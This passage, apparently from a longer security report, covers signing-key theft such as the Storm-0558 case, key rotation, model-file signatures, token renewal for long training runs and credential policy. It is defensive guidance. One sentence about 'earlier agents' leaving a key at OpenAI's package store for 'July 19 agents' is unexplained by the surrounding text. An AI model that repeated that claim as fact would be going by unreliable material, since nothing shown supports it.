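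A consumer key should not have given access to government mailboxes in any case. Microsoft kept separate keys for consumer and business accounts but, at customers' request, began publishing both sets of public keys in one place. It did not adequately update its token-checking software to distinguish the two sets, so the business email service accepted tokens signed with the consumer key.

The State Department noticed unusual access on June 15 and told Microsoft the next day. Microsoft first suspected stolen devices or stolen tokens, and didn't realize until about June 26 that someone was forging tokens. The Cyber Safety Review Board dates the main repairs to June 24–27, when Microsoft revoked the key and cleared stored data so that its services would stop accepting credentials derived from the key. The group almost immediately began phishing to regain access to the same mailboxes, which suggests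 that the revocation worked.

When the inquiry ended, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group got the key. It suspected a link to an intrusion in 2021 but had no specific evidence. This uncertainty is the best argument for retiring keys on schedule. If Microsoft had retired the key in 2021, a copy would have been useless in 2023, no matter when the group had stolen it.

### Making a signing key harder to steal and less useful

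If OpenAI's package store had kept its signing key in a hardware security module, the earlier agents could not have left a copy for the July 19 agents to find. An intruder who controls the program that sends requests to the module can still get tokens signed until staff remove the intruder, and those tokens remain valid until they expire or services reject the key. The signing service should therefore reject requests for long-lived tokens, and it should run separately from the applications that request them.

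The Cyber Safety Review Board says conventional hardware modules may not be able to handle the volume of tokens that some cloud providers issue, and recommends isolated key storage in those cases. Microsoft has since moved its consumer token signing to confidential virtual machines, which keep a program's memory encrypted while it runs, according to *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing with Azure Confidential VMs Following Storm-0558 Breach*.

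Separate keys limit how much a thief can reach with one stolen key. A laboratory can use one key for test systems and another for production, or one for each cluster. The inquiry suggests that cloud providers could even use a separate key for each customer. More keys mean more rotations, so this is practical only if rotation is automated. Every service must also check that a key belongs to the right group. Microsoft already had separate keys, but the separation failed because the checking software did not enforce it.

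Services can also check that the issuer actually issued a token. After an attack on its systems in 2009, Google redesigned its identity system to rely as much as possible on tokens that it records in a database when it issues them. A forged token has a valid signature but no matching record, so the service rejects it. This check gives up the main convenience of self-contained tokens, and the inquiry notes that it does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins. Some providers instead put secret data into each token, and a token without the data sets off an alarm. An attacker who studies enough genuine tokens may learn to copy the data, so this method is useful mainly as an extra check.

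### Replacing a signing key

An issuer usually publishes its current public keys as a list on the web, with an identifier for each key. Each token includes the identifier of the key that signed it, so the issuer can replace a key without interrupting anyone. Services keep a copy of the list so that they do not have to download it for every request.

1. The issuer creates a new key pair and adds the public key to the list, but keeps signing with the old private key.
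2. It waits 24 hours, until every service has the new public key.
3. It starts signing with the new private key and destroys the old one.
4. It waits an hour for the last token signed with the old key to expire.
5. It removes the old public key from the list. Services stop accepting the old key as they refresh their copies, over the next 24 hours.

The whole process takes 49 hours. An unfinished step can cause trouble years later, as it did with Microsoft's key, so the issuer should test at the end that services reject a token signed with the old key. The issuer also needs an alarm for any key that stays on the list past its planned date.

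If keys are replaced automatically every month, as in the inquiry's example, a thief whose theft would otherwise go unnoticed for a year has access for about 15 days on average, according to the exposure-window formula. The overlap adds up to two more days. This assumes that the thief cannot return for the next key, so monthly replacement works best with isolated storage.

In an emergency the issuer cannot wait 49 hours. It can remove the stolen key from the list immediately, but services with an old copy of the list will accept forged tokens for up to another 24 hours. Services whose copy lacks the new key may also reject genuine tokens. The issuer can avoid these rejections by always keeping a spare public key on the list, so that services already trust it on the day of a theft. The spare private key has to be stored separately from the one in use, because a thief who copies both can keep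 forging tokens after the issuer switches to the spare.

The issuer can deal with the first problem by telling services to clear their copies, as Microsoft did in its own systems, or by having them refresh more often. If services refresh every five minutes, forged tokens stop working within five minutes of the key's removal, but the services then depend more heavily on the list being available. A company that has pasted the public key into its own settings will not see the change, so someone has to contact it.

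### The order of cleanup

After a signing key is stolen, the issuer should replace it before revoking individual tokens. Otherwise, the thief can keep forging tokens during the revocation. If a laboratory revokes 1,000 machines' tokens one by one at two seconds each, the job takes 33 minutes, and the thief can quickly sign another token when it ends. Rejecting the stolen key cancels every token signed with it, including those the laboratory doesn't know about.

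The laboratory must first create the replacement key somewhere the intruder cannot reach, because a new key on a machine the intruder still controls is no better than the old one. If the laboratory cannot be sure the machine is clean, it should create the key on another machine and remove the old machine's ability to request signatures.

After replacing a stolen signing key, the issuer also has to deal with refresh tokens and other renewal credentials. Many issuers store refresh tokens as random strings in a database, so the tokens stay valid when the signing key changes and can be exchanged for access tokens signed with the new key. If the thief had used a forged login to obtain a refresh token, they could still get genuine access tokens after the key was replaced. Revoking all refresh tokens issued since the earliest possible date of theft prevents this, with the minor inconvenience that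 some honest users have to log in again.

The remaining access tokens are mainly from other issuers. For example, a thief may have exchanged a forged platform token for an OpenAI access token, which OpenAI signed with its own key. Replacing the laboratory's key does not affect that token, which can keep working for up to an hour unless the laboratory disables the OpenAI service account behind it. Finally, the staff have to remove any accounts, API keys and registered devices that the thief created.

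Good records make this work much shorter. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud providers log all access to signing keys and keep the logs for at least two years after each key expires. Without such logs, Microsoft could not work out when its signing key was stolen. An owner who doesn't know when a key was stolen has to suspect every token and account created since the key was issued.

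### Signatures on model files

Laboratories also use signing keys to let people check that a model file is genuine. The signer's software computes a short fingerprint of each file in the model and signs the list of fingerprints. A person who downloads the model checks the signature, recomputes the fingerprints and compares them with the list. If a thief with a write token has replaced a file, its fingerprint won't match. The signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model is safe.

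A model may stay in use for years, so its signature needs to stay valid that long. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, issues certificates that last ten minutes, but signatures made with them remain valid after the certificates expire. The Open Source Security Foundation's tool for signing models uses Sigstore by default.

When a laboratory publishes a model this way, the signing program creates a new key pair and proves the laboratory's identity with a login token, for example from its automated build system. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that ties this identity to the new public key. The program signs the list of fingerprints, obtains a trusted timestamp, enters the signature in a public log and discards the private key.

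Suppose the certificate is valid from 12:00 to 12:10 and the trusted record shows that the signature existed at 12:01. Someone who checks the model three years later accepts the signature because the certificate was valid at 12:01. If a thief used a surviving copy of the private key at 12:20, the check would fail because the trusted time would be outside the ten minutes. The certificate's expiry limits when the laboratory can make valid signatures with that key, but signatures made in that period have no end date. An access token is different because a service compares its expiry time with the current time.

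This removes the long-lived key that a thief could steal from the laboratory, but an issuing credential still exists. A thief who takes over the laboratory's build system can get a new ten-minute certificate in the laboratory's name, and the resulting signature will still pass the check years later. The laboratory can watch the public log for signatures it did not make. It then has to tell users to reject those signatures, because cancelling an expired certificate does nothing. Sigstore also has long-lived keys for issuing certificates and signing the log, and everyone who checks a signature depends on those keys being secure. Users must also specify whose signature they expect, because anyone can get a Sigstore certificate in their own name.

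Some laboratories may prefer to sign with their own key that lasts for years, for example to keep entries for unreleased models out of a public log. If someone steals the key, the laboratory has to decide whether signatures it made before the theft should still be accepted. The date the signer writes into the file doesn't help, because a thief can write any date. Without trusted timestamps, nobody can distinguish an old signature from a new forgery, so revoking the key means rejecting every signature made with it.

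With trusted timestamps, the laboratory can revoke the key from a chosen date and keep earlier signatures valid. Suppose it has signed one model a week for four years, 208 in total, and its logs show that an intruder could have reached the key at any time in the last 18 months. It revokes the key from the start of that period, which leaves 130 signatures valid and 78 models to sign again with a new key. Without timestamps, it would have to sign all 208 again. If it had timestamps but, like Microsoft, could not date the theft, it would have to choose a date early enough to be safe, possibly the day it created the key.

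Before signing a model again, the laboratory should compare the files with fingerprints it stored where the intruder could not change them. Otherwise it may put a valid new signature on a file the intruder has altered.

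## What short lifetimes cost researchers

A program with a one-hour token must renew it at least every hour, and a failed renewal can stop its work. Well-designed software can prevent almost all of the resulting loss of computing time. People also lose time when they log in again or wait for someone to approve their access. This time is harder to estimate than the lost computing time and depends mainly on how often people have to do something by hand.

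### Renewal failures on a 30-day run

The 1,000 machines in the example training run need about 720,000 one-hour tokens over 30 days. Suppose each renewal has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing, and the whole run stops if one machine loses its token. The chance of at least one failure during the run is then 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^720,000, or about 51%.

One retry makes this risk negligible if it fails independently of the first attempt. Both attempts then fail once in a trillion renewals, and the chance of losing a token at any point in the run drops to about one in 1.4 million. But the cause of the first failure may still be present a second later. If one retry in ten fails, the run has about a 7% chance of losing a token.

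The program should therefore wait between retries, which it can do only if it starts requesting a new token well before the old one expires. If it starts with 30 minutes left and retries every minute, it gets about 30 attempts. Machines that start together will also request new tokens together, so each should add a random delay. A delay of up to five minutes spreads 1,000 simultaneous requests out to about three a second.

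### Outages at the issuer

Retries do not help while the issuer is down for every machine. If the 1,000 machines renew one-hour tokens with 30 minutes left, each token has between 30 and 60 minutes left when an outage begins, so the run survives any outage shorter than 30 minutes. If the tokens' ages are evenly spread, about 333 machines lose access within 40 minutes, and all of them within an hour.

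The table compares several lifetimes. The fourth column assumes that a thief copies the current token at a random moment and nobody revokes it.

| Lifetime | Renewed every | Outage the run survives | Average time left on a stolen token | Renewals in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 1,440,000 |
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 55 minutes | 4,320,000 |
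| 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours | 360,000 |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours | 60,000 |
| 30 days | Never | Any length | 15 days | 0 |

For short outages, renewing tokens earlier is better than giving them a longer lifetime. Replacing a one-hour token every ten minutes instead of every 30 lets the run survive an outage 20 minutes longer, and raises the average time a thief can use a stolen token from 45 minutes to 55. If the laboratory instead renewed its tokens halfway through their lifetime, they would have to last 100 minutes to survive the same outage, and a thief would have 75 minutes on average. The extra renewals are a light load, at fewer than two a second for the whole cluster. However often it is renewed, a one-hour token will still expire during a two-hour outage.

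Extending token lifetimes from one hour to four would not help a thief who immediately spends 13 minutes copying a terabyte of model weights, because every token in the table has at least 30 minutes left when stolen. It would, however, increase the average loss from stolen computing. At the daily rate of the METR theft, that loss would be about $900 with one-hour tokens renewed every 30 minutes, $3,600 with four-hour tokens and $21,000 with 24-hour tokens.

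### What a stopped run costs

If the run saves a checkpoint every four hours and a failed renewal stops it at a random moment, each machine loses two hours of work on average, plus 20 minutes for the restart. The total is about 2,333 machine-hours, or 0.3% of the run's 720,000. With hourly checkpoints, the loss falls to about 833 machine-hours.

The loss is larger if the machines use the token only for saving, because nobody learns that it has expired until a save fails. By then, each machine has four hours of unsaved work. If the program then crashes, the laboratory loses about 4,333 machine-hours. If it crashes at 11 p.m. and nobody notices until 7 a.m., the idle machines waste another 8,000. An alarm for the crash can therefore save more computing than a longer-lived token.

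Saving checkpoints locally first also helps. Red Hat's *Configuring model checkpointing for distributed training with Kubeflow Trainer V2* describes software that writes each checkpoint to storage on the training machines and then uploads it in the background. Red Hat designed it to keep uploads from holding up training, but it should also let training continue while an expired token delays an upload, provided the program tolerates the failed upload. If a machine fails before the upload, its part of the checkpoint may still be lost.

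### Jobs that stopped when their tokens expired

Public reports of these failures mostly describe programs that kept using an old token, not issuers that refused to renew one. *Access aws s3 for vllm v0.9+* is a question on the forum for Ray, a system that spreads Python programs over many machines. It describes a job that needed to run for days but failed after an hour, when AWS rejected an attempt to save results because the token had expired. The user had begun setting up the storage connection by hand after a change of Python version, and the connection apparently kept the credentials it started with.

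Chandrakasu (2022), in *MLflow 'invalid access token' error*, describes a similar problem with long jobs that report to MLflow, an experiment tracker. The server rejects the token with a 403. A program that renews its token only after a 401, the usual reply to an expired token, would not recover. Chandrakasu's remedy is a longer token lifetime. Huawei Cloud's *Why the Job Fails with the "HDFS_DELEGATION_TOKEN Expired" Exception?* similarly advises administrators of HDFS, a system that stores files across many machines, to set the token's maximum lifetime above the job's expected running time.

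This advice gets the job finished, but a 30-day run would need a 30-day token. If the owner takes 21 days on average to discover a theft, a thief would have access for 9.8 days, according to the exposure-window formula. Some issuers also don't offer tokens that last long enough. HashiCorp's *ExpiredToken Errors During Long Running Apply Runs in Terraform Cloud* describes runs of Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud systems, that fail after about an hour. HashiCorp attributes the failures to a one-hour maximum for sessions of AWS service roles. AWS allows up to 12 hours for roles in general, but that is less than 2% of a 30-day run, so the program would still have to renew its credentials.

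The cause of a failed run is not always obvious from the error message. Eichenberger (2024), in *Error in Azure ML Run*, asked why a training run on Microsoft's cloud had ended with the message "Unauthorized". A Microsoft moderator guessed that the job had run too long, timed out and then failed to authenticate when it retried. Programs should record when each token expires and when they last renewed it, so that engineers can check whether an expired token caused a failure.

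These reports don't show how often expired tokens stop jobs, because people don't post questions about jobs that finish. They do show that a very short lifetime helps engineers find mistakes early. The Ray job failed after an hour, but with a seven-day token the same mistake would have stopped it a week into the run. Engineers can find such mistakes even sooner by testing the program with ten-minute tokens before the real run.

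### Outages from expired certificates and keys

When a shared credential expires, everything that depends on it can fail at once. In December 2018, millions of O2 customers in Britain lost mobile data in an outage that Ericsson, which makes equipment for phone networks, blamed on an expired certificate in its software. An expired certificate on an AI lab's model API would similarly cut off customers, even though the models were still running.

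Shorter certificate lifetimes make outages from expired certificates more likely for organizations that renew by hand. Suppose a laboratory has 500 server certificates and its staff miss one renewal in 1,000, with each miss causing an outage. Renewing each certificate once a year would lead to about one outage every two years, while renewing each 12 times a year would lead to about six outages a year. Automatic renewal is therefore nearly essential under the 47-day limit.

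Old keys can also fail together when a provider changes its rules. The code-hosting company GitLab began enforcing expiry dates on access tokens on May 14, 2024. GitLab's *Job Failed #391771698*, an automatic notice about a failed software build, includes a warning that anyone who sees more 401 replies should check for expired tokens. The warning shows that GitLab expected some disruption, but not that an expired token caused that failure or how many users the change affected. Providers can reduce disruption by applying a new limit to new keys first and giving owners a list of their old ones.

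### How supercomputing centers handle long jobs

The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) runs supercomputers for the US Department of Energy. Its researchers log in with a password and a six-digit code from a phone app, which changes every 30 seconds. NERSC (2018) acknowledged that typing a code for every connection did not suit scripts, so it developed a service called sshproxy. A researcher enters the password and code once and receives an SSH key with a certificate that lasts 24 hours. According to NERSC's *Using sshproxy*, the center no longer lets users log in with their own SSH keys, which had no expiry date.

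A job can run for longer than 24 hours because the 24-hour limit applies to logging in. A researcher logs in, submits the job to the center's scheduler and can then disconnect. The job runs inside the center and needs the researcher's SSH key only if it has to connect to another machine that requires the key. A laboratory can likewise issue daily login certificates to engineers and give each job its own renewable identity.

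This arrangement doesn't suit automated processes outside the center that have to log in repeatedly, such as a script that sends new measurements every night. For these, NERSC (2019) offered keys that lasted longer, such as a week. The center approved a list of people for each type of key, and those people could request new keys as often as they liked until their permission ended, typically after a year. According to NERSC's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA)*, the center still reviews every request for a long-term key.

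NERSC sets separate time limits for keys and for permission to request them, a practice worth copying. If a key lasts a week and the permission lasts a year, a thief who copies the key can use it for at most a week, but the researcher needs approval only once a year. Making researchers reapply each time a key expired would add about 50 approvals a year without shortening the thief's access.

When a key has expired, neither the user's computer nor the server displays an expiry message, and the server simply prompts for a password and code. A person at a keyboard can work out what has happened, but an unattended script may wait indefinitely for input. The sshproxy program can prevent this confusion for some users by loading the key into their SSH software with a matching expiry time.

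At some centers, the job itself depends on a credential that expires. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, uses Kerberos tickets to identify users and separate tokens to control access to their files. Both expire by default, and users need special tools to keep long jobs from being interrupted. A laboratory that moves to short-lived credentials should include such tools in its standard job software so that each researcher doesn't have to find or write one.

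### Logins, notebooks and approvals

Researchers spend much more time logging in if they have to do it for every connection instead of once a day. Suppose a researcher connects to the cluster 20 times a day and each full login takes 20 seconds. Over 250 working days, the logins take about 28 hours. With a key that lasts all day, they take about 1.4 hours. These totals leave out the time it takes to return to a difficult problem after an interruption, which may matter more than the login itself.

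Researchers can also avoid repeated logins by making new sessions share an existing SSH connection. The University of Sheffield's *Tips for working with MFA* shows users of its computing clusters how to do this. In its example, the connection stays available for ten minutes after the last session closes. However, an intruder on the researcher's laptop could also use the open connection without a password or code.

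Notebooks are harder to manage because they mix interactive work with long calculations. If a token expires while a researcher is trying out a few lines of code, the researcher can log in again and continue. If the researcher starts a ten-hour calculation at 6 p.m. with a one-hour token and goes home, the calculation may fail at its first request after 7 p.m. A notebook service should therefore be able to renew tokens in the background for a calculation the user has started, up to an overall limit such as 24 hours.

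Official instructions sometimes encourage researchers to use fixed tokens instead of short-lived ones. Databricks, which runs data and machine-learning systems, tells users who get a login error when a program loads training data to put an API token in the program's environment variables. Users who train on several machines are told to do the same on every worker machine. This fixes the error but leaves every machine with a copy of a token that does not renew itself.

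Researchers often work with people at other institutions, who may need access to the same files and jobs. NERSC's *Collaboration Accounts* describes a safer way to provide it than the easy solution of sending everyone the same key. The leader of a project requests a shared account, and each member then uses their own password and code to get a 24-hour key to it. Because the members don't share a password or key, removing one person doesn't require a new key for everyone else.

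Waiting for approval can take far longer than logging in. Suppose a visiting researcher's access ends every 30 days and renewing it takes two working days. The researcher would be locked out for about 24 working days a year, nearly a tenth of the working year. Sending the renewal request a week before access ended would usually prevent the lockout without changing the 30-day limit.

### Whether friction leads people to riskier keys

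Engineers often argue that strict limits backfire because frustrated researchers will share keys or use personal accounts. A few examples support this, including sshproxy-rust, an unofficial program that requests NERSC's daily key automatically. To do so, it keeps in the computer's protected credential storage the user's password and the secret that generates the six-digit codes. This is safer than keeping them in an ordinary file, but a thief who obtained both could request a new key every day until the user changed them, so the key's 24-hour lifetime would no longer limit how long the thief had access.

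Someone also requested a similar feature for the password manager 1Password, in *Download SSH key from remote server using saved credentials*. One program and one anonymous request show that some users dislike the daily login, but not how many avoid it.

*Pushed by Accident* (2022) surveyed 109 developers, recruited from GitHub and a website for freelancers, and interviewed 14 who had experienced a leak. Only six of the 109 (5.5%) mentioned short-lived or regularly rotated secrets as a way to prevent leaks. Nearly all the interviewees complained about the time or money needed to adopt secret-management tools. One described a colleague who created a code repository outside the company's systems, possibly under a personal account. The interviewee's team saw this as a problem to solve through training or policy.

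However, friction was not the main cause of the leaks. Eight of the 14 interviewees had used no method of preventing leaks before their incident, so they were not evading strict rules. Others blamed new colleagues who didn't understand the consequences. In the survey, 30.3% of developers had experienced a leak, but only 6.4% reported trying and failing to use a method for handling secrets. The researchers suggest that some developers never tried one, or did not connect the leak with the method they used.

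*What Challenges Do Developers Face About Checked-in Secrets in Software Artifacts?* (2023) analyzed 779 questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer websites. Developers most often asked how to store secrets when deploying software, followed by how to store them in source code, hide them there and remove them from a project's history. None of these four problems is about credentials expiring too soon, but the study selected questions about secrets in code and other project files, so it would have missed most complaints about frequent logins.

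Neil, Mungara and colleagues (2025), in *It Should Be Easy but*, watched 21 computer science master's students use secrets managers for the first time. All but one had handled secrets in a job or internship. Each student used one of three products and had 30 minutes for each of two tasks. The first task was to move a secret from a Python file into the product and then display it from the command line. All 21 succeeded, taking about 11 minutes on average. Seven tried a method that the product's instructions did not recommend.

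The second task was to run the Python program so that it received the secret from the product. This took only one command, but three students ran out of time, and the average was over 16 minutes, counting those three as 30 minutes each. Fourteen students tried workarounds, and 12 looked for help outside the official instructions. Seventeen said problems with the instructions for the command made the task harder. Some, for instance, thought they had to use the programming tool shown in an example.

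The students had no work deadline and no expiring key, so the experiment did not directly test the effect of short lifetimes. They also could not use AI assistants, which many developers now use for this kind of problem. But the experiment shows that even motivated people with some experience will try workarounds when they don't understand the approved method. A laboratory that introduces one-hour tokens should therefore provide a working example for each common kind of job and watch a few new researchers try the examples.

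Together, the studies support the claim that people work around security tools they find slow or confusing, but they do not show that short lifetimes lead people to use shared or personal keys. To test that, a laboratory could count the long-lived keys in researchers' files before and after it shortens token lifetimes, ideally with some teams switching later than others.

### Security and the speed of research

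RAND, a US research organization, interviewed about 30 experts for its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report describes five levels of security, from level 1, which protects against amateurs, to level 5, which protects against the top operations of the most capable states. It recommends single sign-on at level 1, which can save time because people use one login for many services. But at level 4, RAND expects significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience and efficiency than at lower levels.

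The experts disagreed most about measures at levels 4 and 5 that would harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Some thought a laboratory could protect its weights only if the number of people with access was in the low tens. Others thought this limit unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND's main suggestion for easing this conflict is to let researchers work with the weights through restricted software that makes copying difficult. A researcher could then run experiments on a model without holding a credential that allows downloading it.

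Restricting a token to submitting experiments protects weights better than shortening its lifetime does, because a thief who steals even a week-long token may not be able to copy the weights. But researchers sometimes need to examine a model in ways the restriction doesn't allow. Experts disagreed about limits on how fast data can leave systems that hold the weights. Some thought these limits would hardly affect normal work, while others thought they would severely disrupt it.

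In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. They judge that the two lowest levels impose little burden and match good industry practice. At levels 4 and 5, they expect protecting this knowledge to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does, because researchers' ideas are in conversations, documents and people's memories as well as on servers. Protecting them may require limits on travel and communication, which would affect far more of a researcher's day than a token that software renews in the background.

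Both reports deal with security as a whole, so their warnings about productivity don't apply equally to every measure. Frequent approvals, separate computers and restrictions on what colleagues may discuss burden researchers much more than automatic renewal, which takes almost no effort once it works. The argument that "security slows research" is therefore too broad to justify keeping long-lived keys on a training cluster.

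Weak security also takes up staff time, as Cloudflare found when it replaced more than 5,000 credentials after the 2023 intrusion. A fair comparison would include both the chance of such a disruption and the daily work of preventing it.

No published study appears to measure how much research an AI laboratory loses to short-lived credentials. RAND's conclusions about productivity are experts' judgments. The failure reports describe individual jobs, and the developer studies don't compare credential lifetimes. SentinelOne had no comparison group for the time savings it reported. Laboratories could measure this themselves by recording machine-hours lost to expired credentials, time spent on logins and days spent waiting for approval.

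### Remedies and their limits

The most useful remedy for tokens that expire during long jobs is a small program on each machine that renews them. It requests each new token before the old one expires, retries if the request fails, and writes the new token to a protected file for the training program to reread. Engineers can write and test this code once instead of relying on every researcher to do it correctly.

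If the renewal program crashes just after renewing a one-hour token, the job loses access an hour later. The cluster should restart the program automatically and warn an engineer if any token has less than 20 minutes left. The program should also authenticate through the platform rather than with a researcher's stored password, which would give it the same weakness as the unofficial NERSC tool.

Some jobs can reasonably use a long-lived key if it permits very little. For example, a thief who stole a key that can only read a public dataset would get files that anyone can download, so the main risk is a bill for the downloads. The long-lived key also lets the job keep reading the data during an outage at the token issuer. This reasoning doesn't apply to a key that can write checkpoints, because a thief could damage or replace them. The laboratory should also keep the public data in a separate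 account, so that the key can't gain access to something valuable later, as old Google Maps keys did when customers switched on Gemini.

Spending caps limit the loss from a stolen key to a paid model without interrupting normal work. Suppose a team usually spends $2,000 a day and sets a daily cap of $5,000. While the team works normally, a thief can spend at most $3,000 a day, or $63,000 over 21 days. METR's stolen key, which The Stack reported had no natural spending ceiling, was used for about $600,000 of model access in a similar period. If the thief reaches the cap, the team's own requests start to fail, which is inconvenient but makes the theft easy to notice.

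A cap set too low can stop a large evaluation halfway through, so researchers need a quick way to raise it temporarily. Caps also don't protect against a thief who wants data, because a few inexpensive requests could reveal an unreleased model's abilities or retrieve a confidential file.

Laboratories can also reserve the strictest controls for their most sensitive work. At METR, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can generate or see its output, and each evaluation has its own restricted copy of the relevant code. METR shares its methods, test tasks and computing systems more widely among its staff, so the extra steps slow down only the few people who work with the unreleased model.

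## Setting lifetimes and revocation deadlines

A credential policy is an organization's written rules on how long each kind of credential may last, who is responsible for it, and how soon someone must revoke it after a reported theft. It also has to cover departing staff, outages at the issuer and jobs that cannot follow the normal rules. Standards often require organizations to set these rules but let them choose the lifetimes and deadlines.

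### Lifetimes in standards and law

NIST's main catalogue of security controls for US government systems leaves some values for each organization to set. One control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-2(3): Disable Accounts*, requires organizations to disable accounts that have expired, no longer belong to anyone or have been inactive. The organization chooses both the period of inactivity and the deadline for disabling accounts. This lets it suit the rule to its own risks, but it can also comply while setting very long periods. Tarleton State University's *AC-2(3): Access Control* sets 180 days for all accounts except students'. Read literally, this lets an account stay open for six months after its owner leaves.

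NIST gives lifetimes for people's login sessions and for cryptographic keys, but it did not write either set for API keys. A newer NIST draft, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), sets a baseline lifetime for signed tokens and lets organizations vary it according to whether they can revoke tokens and detect a compromise. How long it recommends using a signing key depends partly on whether the key serves more than one customer, since a thief with a shared key could forge tokens for all of them. NIST stopped taking comments on the draft on January 30, 2026. Following the guidance is voluntary unless a contract or government policy requires it.

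OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, has also ranked the risks of non-human identities, meaning the accounts and keys that programs use. An unofficial Japanese translation, *OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10 ja*, lists improper offboarding (failing to remove access that nobody needs any more) first and long-lived secrets seventh. This order fits incidents such as Cloudflare's, where the attacker used credentials that staff thought were unused. The two risks overlap, however, because a forgotten one-hour token soon expires even if nobody removes it.

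The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers security as a whole, and its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary but suggests that it may influence what the rest of the world expects of AI developers. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for models and the physical infrastructure behind them. The European Commission's text (2025) adds that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may use other means to show that they comply with the underlying law, which the Commission was due to start enforcing on August 2, 2026.

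A laboratory has to translate a word like "adequate" into settings on its own systems. RAND's five security levels can help, because they describe which attackers a laboratory aims to withstand. A laboratory preparing for a skilled state operation should assume that a thief will use a stolen credential within minutes and avoid obvious signs such as a large bill.

Published descriptions of security at AI organizations do not always include credential lifetimes. METR lists its controls in some detail, including regular access reviews and security tests at least once a year, but does not give lifetimes. After its API key was stolen, METR reported that it had shortened credential lifetimes, but not by how much, so outsiders cannot tell whether a stolen key would now work for three weeks or an hour.

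### Limits that administrators can enforce

A written limit is much more reliable if the platform refuses credentials that exceed it. The four platforms in the table differ in how far they let administrators enforce limits this way.

| Platform | Available limit | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1 to 366 days for personal access tokens | Administrators can be exempt |
| Hugging Face | Fine-grained tokens only, or approval of each token | Neither policy sets a maximum lifetime |
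| AWS | At most 12 hours for role sessions | User access keys have no end date |
| Google Cloud | An expiry date on service-account keys | Keys have no end date unless the customer sets one |

GitHub (2024) introduced its lifetime limit for both classic tokens, which have broad permissions, and fine-grained tokens, which can have much narrower ones. An administrator can, for example, allow 90 days for fine-grained tokens and only seven for classic ones, which gives people a reason to switch. GitHub also started allowing fine-grained tokens with no end date for personal projects, because developers had said they needed this before they could give up classic tokens. It accepted a longer lifetime in return for narrower permissions, which is often a good trade.

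GitHub's *Enforcing policies for personal access tokens in your enterprise* says that organizations by default limit fine-grained tokens to 366 days and set no limit for classic ones. When an administrator sets a shorter limit, GitHub blocks existing tokens that exceed it from the organization but does not revoke them, so they may still work elsewhere. According to *New Expiry Requirements for Personal API Tokens*, CircleCI, which runs automated software builds, requires new tokens to expire within a year but lets existing ones work as before. GitHub's method is safer because it applies the limit to existing tokens, and the oldest of those have had the most time to leak, but it is also more likely to stop a job without warning.

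A maximum lifetime of about a year is common. GitLab proposed 365 days for personal access tokens (PATs) in *Remove Support for "Blank" value on Maximum Allowable Lifetime for PATs*, while the US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Automated PAT Expiration* sets 90 days for tokens to the department's GitHub organizations. Limits this long do little to shorten exposure when owners notice a theft within a few weeks, but they eventually disable forgotten tokens.

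### A named owner

If nobody knows which programs use a key, staff may hesitate to revoke it. GitHub had this problem with its own code. In early 2025 it had more than 11,000 active internal repositories, most without a clear owner. When its staff found secrets in them, they could replace the secrets but could not tell what would break or whom to ask.

GitHub required every repository to have a service, a team or an employee as its owner. It filled in the owners of about 1,500 repositories from an existing list of services, then posted a warning in each remaining repository. If nobody claimed a repository within 30 days, GitHub archived it, which made it read-only but deleted nothing. In under 45 days, about 3,000 repositories had confirmed owners and GitHub had archived roughly 8,000.

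A laboratory can use almost the same procedure for credentials. It lists every credential the issuer still accepts, asks people to claim them, disables the unclaimed ones after 30 days and deletes them later. Disabling a key is riskier than archiving a repository, because programs can still read an archived repository but cannot use a disabled key at all. Even archiving set off an alarm at GitHub, because a monitoring system could no longer write to one of the repositories.

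GitHub also realized that faulty data in its list of services could make the program archive thousands of repositories that had owners. The program now counts the changes it is about to make and stops if there are too many. A credential clean-up needs the same safeguard, because if it normally disables ten keys a night and one night finds 600 without owners, the ownership list is probably wrong.

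GitHub recommends that a team or service own anything that has to outlast one person's employment, and it accepts a team as owner only if the team has at least two members. This applies to the credentials for a long training run. The owner should keep a list of the programs that use each credential, but the security team must be able to revoke a credential without the owner's permission.

### Departures and finished projects

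Standards agree that an organization should cancel a departing employee's credentials but differ on how quickly. The NIST control in Open Security Architecture's *PS-04 Personnel Termination* lets the organization set the deadline for disabling access. The Center for Internet Security's *16.7*, from an older version of its checklist, calls for an automated process that disables accounts immediately when someone leaves or changes responsibilities. It recommends disabling accounts rather than deleting them, to preserve the records of what each person did.

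Immediate cancellation is practical for personal credentials. Since June 2026, GitHub (2026) has given the owners of a company's account two ways to cancel all of one user's credentials in a single action, and owners should check which one they are using. The first cancels the user's access to resources behind the company's single sign-on but leaves the tokens and SSH keys in place. The second deletes the tokens and keys, and is available only for accounts that the company manages.

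Neither action cancels a shared key that the person may have copied. If an engineer on the 1,000-machine run could read the tracker key, the laboratory has to rotate that key when she leaves. Ten such keys and 30 departures a year would require up to 300 rotations a year. Individual or short-lived credentials avoid most of this work.

METR relies on its normal departure process for the vast majority of changes and uses periodic reviews to catch what it misses. If a laboratory reviews access every three months, a missed credential will remain active for about 45 days on average. Monthly reviews would reduce this to about 15 days, and software can compare the staff list with the credential list every night.

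The end of a project is easier to miss than an employee's departure, because the personnel department doesn't announce it. A laboratory can give each project its own service account with an end date and disable the account on that date unless the owner extends it. Many organizations have no formal process for either case. Astrix Security's *OWASP NHI Top 10* gives the same 51% figure as Kolhe and attributes it to a Cloud Security Alliance report.

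### From a report to revocation

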